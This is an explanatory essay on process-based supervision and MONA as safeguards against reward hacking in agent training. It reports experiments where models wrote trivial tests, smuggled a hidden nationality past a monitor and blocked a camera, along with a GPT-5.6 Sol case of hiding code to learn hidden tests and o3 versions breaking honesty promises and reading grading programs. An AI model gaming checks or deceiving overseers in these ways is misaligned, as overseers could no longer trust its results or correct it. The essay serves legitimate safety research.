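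The developer should also track the number of steps, tool calls and tokens per run, and the share of runs that hit a limit. A sharp change in either direction is worth investigating, but it doesn't prove gaming. In *ExpRL* (2026), a model trained with process rewards almost stopped dividing its answers into steps, mainly because of a penalty on length. Step counts can also mislead when they are part of the reward, and they are easier to disguise than token or tool-call counts. In *Beyond Token Length* (2025), a model rewarded for using fewer steps began, after a while, to merge several steps into one paragraph.

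These numbers don't replace reading the runs. The most useful runs to read are the failed ones with the highest process rewards, along with a random sample of successful ones. Cheng and colleagues found that their model's last "correct" answers before the collapse were long and repetitive, but the answer checker had accepted them. They then gave no reward to answers that a repetition detector flagged, and the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. A measure meant to warn of gaming is therefore more reliable if the developer keeps it out of the reward.

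## Judging process supervision as a safety measure

Agents can game both step scores and outcome scores, so process rewards aren't automatically safer. Whether they help depends on what information the grader has when it scores a step, and on whether training also credits that step with later results.

### Ought's argument

Developers can't write a formula for a long-term goal such as avoiding side effects that people would dislike if they understood them. They have to reward something they can measure, and that measure can't fully separate good results from ones that only seem good. Ought expects that, as AI systems become more capable, some will find it easier to score higher on the measure by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the work. An outcome reward would then reinforce that behavior.

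If a supervisor instead approves each step because there is a good reason for it, the agent has no measure of a distant outcome to game. People already trust some things on this basis. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, although nobody had launched a series of similar telescopes first.

Ought's other reason is that some outcomes come too late to train on, or never come. A developer can't wait decades to reward a forecast of a vaccine's long-term effects. If AI improves only where feedback is fast, it will get better at holding people's attention and persuading them in short conversations, but fall behind at policy and long-range planning.

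Ought therefore wants to split long tasks into short ones that people can judge. For example, to find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system could clarify the question, search for papers, check each study's relevance and risk of bias, and summarize the studies that pass. A person can check each of these steps without knowing whether the supplements worked. Chai and colleagues' forecasting rubric, which scored an agent's research on questions that were still open, follows the same principle. But if the supervisors are wrong about what makes a step good, they can't use outcomes to correct the mistake.

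Most of the process rewards described so far don't meet Ought's standard, because the training code combines them with an outcome reward or credits each step with the scores of later steps. An agent trained this way learns steps that look good and also lead to a high final score, so it can still learn a harmful strategy that the step grader doesn't detect.

### Training on one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a way to remove that incentive. It distinguishes single-action reward hacks from multi-step hacks, which need at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

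Suppose the shop's agent asks for permission to edit shipping records to correct addresses. An overseer would probably approve. The agent later uses the permission to mark unsent orders as shipped. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits both steps with the resulting reward, so the agent learns to ask for the permission in order to misuse it.

In ordinary training, the best action at step $t$ is the one that maximizes

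$$r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

where $r$ is the reward for a step and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. MONA drops the sum and maximizes only

$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps the overseer expects to be useful. In the example, training never credits the request for permission with the reward from the later false records. But if the grader accepts a false record, the agent is still rewarded for falsifying it, because that hack takes only one step.

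Farquhar and colleagues prove that with perfect approval, where $r^A$ equals the expected later reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is just as good. If $r^A$ instead equals the expected later reward when a human expert takes over after the step, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. This is because at each step the agent picks the action with the highest expected reward given that the expert continues, which can't be worse than the expert's own choice.

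The approval must not depend on what actually happened after the step. This excludes labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, which depend on final answers.

### MONA's experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments that they designed to contain a multi-step hack. Both methods used the same rewards in each comparison.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better code, as judged by those separate tests.

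The test score counted for a tenth as much as the code score. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both get full marks, and the code then passes 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. Under ordinary training, the total reward is 0.7 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. When MONA trains the test-writing step, both kinds earn 0.1. This removes the reason to write trivial tests, but the reason to write thorough ones has to come from the overseer or the model's existing habits.

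In the second environment, the same model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the original applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

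The third was a small grid where an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per move. A camera was supposed to end the run after the first box, but the agent could block its view with a box and score twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers let the agent plan for rewards further ahead, it became more likely to block the camera. But when they added errors to the approval scores, the agent needed to plan further ahead to do the task well. A developer can therefore choose a middle setting, where training counts the next few rewards and relies on approval for everything after them.

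Another test shows why approval mustn't depend on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each decision and used the copy's result as the approval. The trained model learned to pass the nationality to the frozen copy, so the hack returned even though each step was still trained separately.

These experiments support the explanation of how MONA works, but they provide little evidence about long, realistic tasks. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model to write incorrect solutions at first so that training had something to improve.

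### Does human approval limit ability?

The clearest drawback of MONA is that an agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have given it a low score.

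Steven Byrnes expects the burden to be much larger. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, he imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes emailing a bolt supplier to ask what temperature it tempers its steel at. To train the AI to make useful proposals, the auditor must be able to pick this email out of perhaps a million similar ones that wouldn't advance the project, not just confirm that it is reasonable. That could require redoing much of the design.

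Byrnes thinks process supervision would most hinder steps that gather information. If the AI proposes buying a $225 laser safety standard because it is unsure about a rule, the auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure and can only reward questions that seem likely to help. Their likely value is easy to judge for the stock check, since everyone knows that shops run out of lamps, but harder when the agent's doubt comes from something it noticed 80 steps earlier. He concludes that the loss in performance for very capable AI could be "potentially infinite", meaning that it might achieve nothing significant.

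One reply is that judging a plan is usually easier than making and carrying it out. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could also get help from a research team or a prediction market, and that the agent could explain its reasons before the overseer scores a step. However, these explanations give the agent another way to mislead the overseer. Byrnes also limits his claim by assuming that advanced AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does during its lifetime. He allows that process supervision might not have hampered AI systems at the time of writing, and might even have helped them.

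Existing results don't settle the dispute. Uesato and colleagues found that imitating human solutions gave about the same accuracy as outcome-based training, but they tested this on grade-school maths, where people can easily write good solutions. In later experiments, most of the agents that gained from step rewards also received an outcome reward. Testing Byrnes's claim would require long tasks where the agent knows more than its overseer and gets no reward for the result.

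Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, because developers could still detect most reward hacks and the harm was limited. Multi-step hacks have since appeared outside experiments designed to produce them. When the testing organisation METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model used its intermediate submissions to hide code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. METR caught this, so the case doesn't overturn the advice, but MONA is meant to avoid reinforcing this kind of preparation.

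### Approved steps in a bad plan

Byrnes also points out that each approved step is the outcome of a process that nobody sees. An AI might think for five hours before proposing an email, but the overseer would judge only the email. Training would reward whatever thinking leads to highly rated proposals, which could include skilled planning and accurate predictions of what the overseer will like.

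He agrees that training on separate steps solves one important problem. Without it, an AI might gain a little influence or money unnoticed, do better at its task as a result, and have that behaviour reinforced until it becomes dangerous. But he thinks an AI could still develop long-term goals. Auditors care about the consequences of a step, so an AI that also cares about consequences will often propose steps they rate highly, and training won't remove its goals. The AI could then propose a step that the auditors approve but that begins a plan they wouldn't want.

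Holden Karnofsky, whose version of process supervision Byrnes was assessing, replied that this seems noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding an AI for pursuing unintended outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes one incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that an agent will never attempt them for some other reason.

### Spending supervision on outcomes instead

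Expert time is limited, and developers may do better to spend it on improving the outcome measure. In the programming experiment, every problem came with ten to twenty reliable tests that the researchers kept out of training. A developer who rewarded passing those tests would not need to let the model write its own, and this particular hack would disappear. Adding orders with only one colour of lamp in stock, as suggested earlier, also improves the outcome measure.

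Better outcome tests work best when people can check results soon and can foresee how an agent might cheat. They don't help with Ought's decades-long forecasts. But when a task has checkable results, a developer should compare the cost of better outcome tests with the cost of step labels before choosing process supervision.

Commercial pressure also favours outcome-based training. Ought acknowledges that training a whole system on one measure can almost always improve that measure, even if people can no longer understand its parts. Ought hopes that a process-based system could reject such changes to itself. A commenter on Ought's essay doubts that the system's maintainers would keep a rule that lowers its performance. According to another comment, they have a practical reason to keep it, because a system trained only on outcomes may behave badly in conditions its training didn't cover.

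### What outcome training does to motives

An agent can also do the right thing only because it expects a grader to reward it, which researchers call reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses two examples to distinguish this from reward hacking. A game-playing program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward, though it has no concept of reward. A model that decides not to cheat on a programming test because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

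During training, a reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers intend can behave identically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They make two copies of the model and fine-tune each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learns that the grader prefers a behaviour $f$ and that another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

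$$R(\text{grader prefers } f) - R(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

where $R$ is how often the copy does $f$. (For most comparisons, they use log-odds instead of the plain rates.) The second authority is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too.

They first tried the method on three models trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right authority each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

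| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing the task | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents. So the most important new belief was that the grader rewards honesty. This belief made the model mostly honest, even though the model had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. In 14 coding evaluations, the model also sided with the grader more often as training progressed, while its preferences between other authorities changed little.

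These results come from a single training run and don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. Outcome training therefore doesn't always produce measurable reward-seeking, and it isn't yet clear which differences between the two models explain the different results.

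### Why a habit can spread without being rewarded

Some researchers now describe such changes with equations from population genetics. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GRPO to train a small simulated policy on a reward that depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that did not affect the reward still became more common if it tended to accompany good actions, and rarer if it tended to accompany bad ones.

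The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar idea to predict how common a behaviour will become. In simplified form, each batch of training changes the log-odds $L$ of the behaviour by

$$\Delta L = \kappa\eta\, g$$

where $g$ is how far the behaviour's average reward exceeds that of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training method. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 1% of runs and $\kappa\eta g$ is 0.05. If both numbers stay constant, it will do so in half of its runs after about 92 batches. With $\kappa\eta$ measured on one run, predicted and actual reward gains had a correlation of 0.79 across 318 runs. The same approach predicted whether particular kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards.

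Thinking about the grader may spread especially well because it can help on many kinds of task, whereas a trick for one kind of task helps only there. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely for this reason. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a general framework for measuring such training pressures, so researchers can test arguments like this one quantitatively.

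### Would process rewards escape the same pressure?

The equation doesn't require the reward to come at the end of a run. An agent trained with process rewards also has a grader, and it gets many more scores from which to learn what that grader rewards. The important quantity is $g$, the extra reward the agent gets from thinking about the grader instead of just doing the work. If the grader is a program that compares the shop's database with the correct one, thinking about it earns the agent little more than handling the order correctly would. A judge that reads the agent's explanations may be easier to sway with flattery and false confidence, so replacing the database check with such a judge could increase reward-seeking.

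One advantage of process rewards is that a step grader that sees the agent's actions can penalize bad behavior even when the final result passes. For example, Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 often searched for the grading program and read it, which an outcome reward doesn't penalize if the result passes. Penalizing thoughts as well as actions is riskier, because it can make the model's written reasoning less informative.

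MONA would change how far ahead a reward-seeking agent looks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that an AI might pursue a high score for each separate action instead of for the whole run. Such an agent would have no reason to prepare a hack for later, but it would have a reason to make each proposal look better than it is. Byrnes expects its explanations to gradually become manipulative, and false where auditors can't check them. He considers this much less dangerous than an AI that manipulates people into helping it escape. Misleading explanations would still do serious damage in the long-range research and planning that Ought hopes to improve, because there may be no outcome showing that the approved steps were wrong.

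None of these experiments compares reward-seeking after outcome training with reward-seeking after process training. A researcher could do so by training copies of one model on the same tasks, one with an outcome reward, one with step rewards added, and one with MONA. At several points in training, the researcher would give each copy Højmark and colleagues' paired documents, adapted to describe its own grader. If the MONA copy came to side with the grader as quickly as the outcome-reward copy, training on separate steps might still prevent multi-step hacks, but it wouldn't have made the model give more weight to what its developers want.
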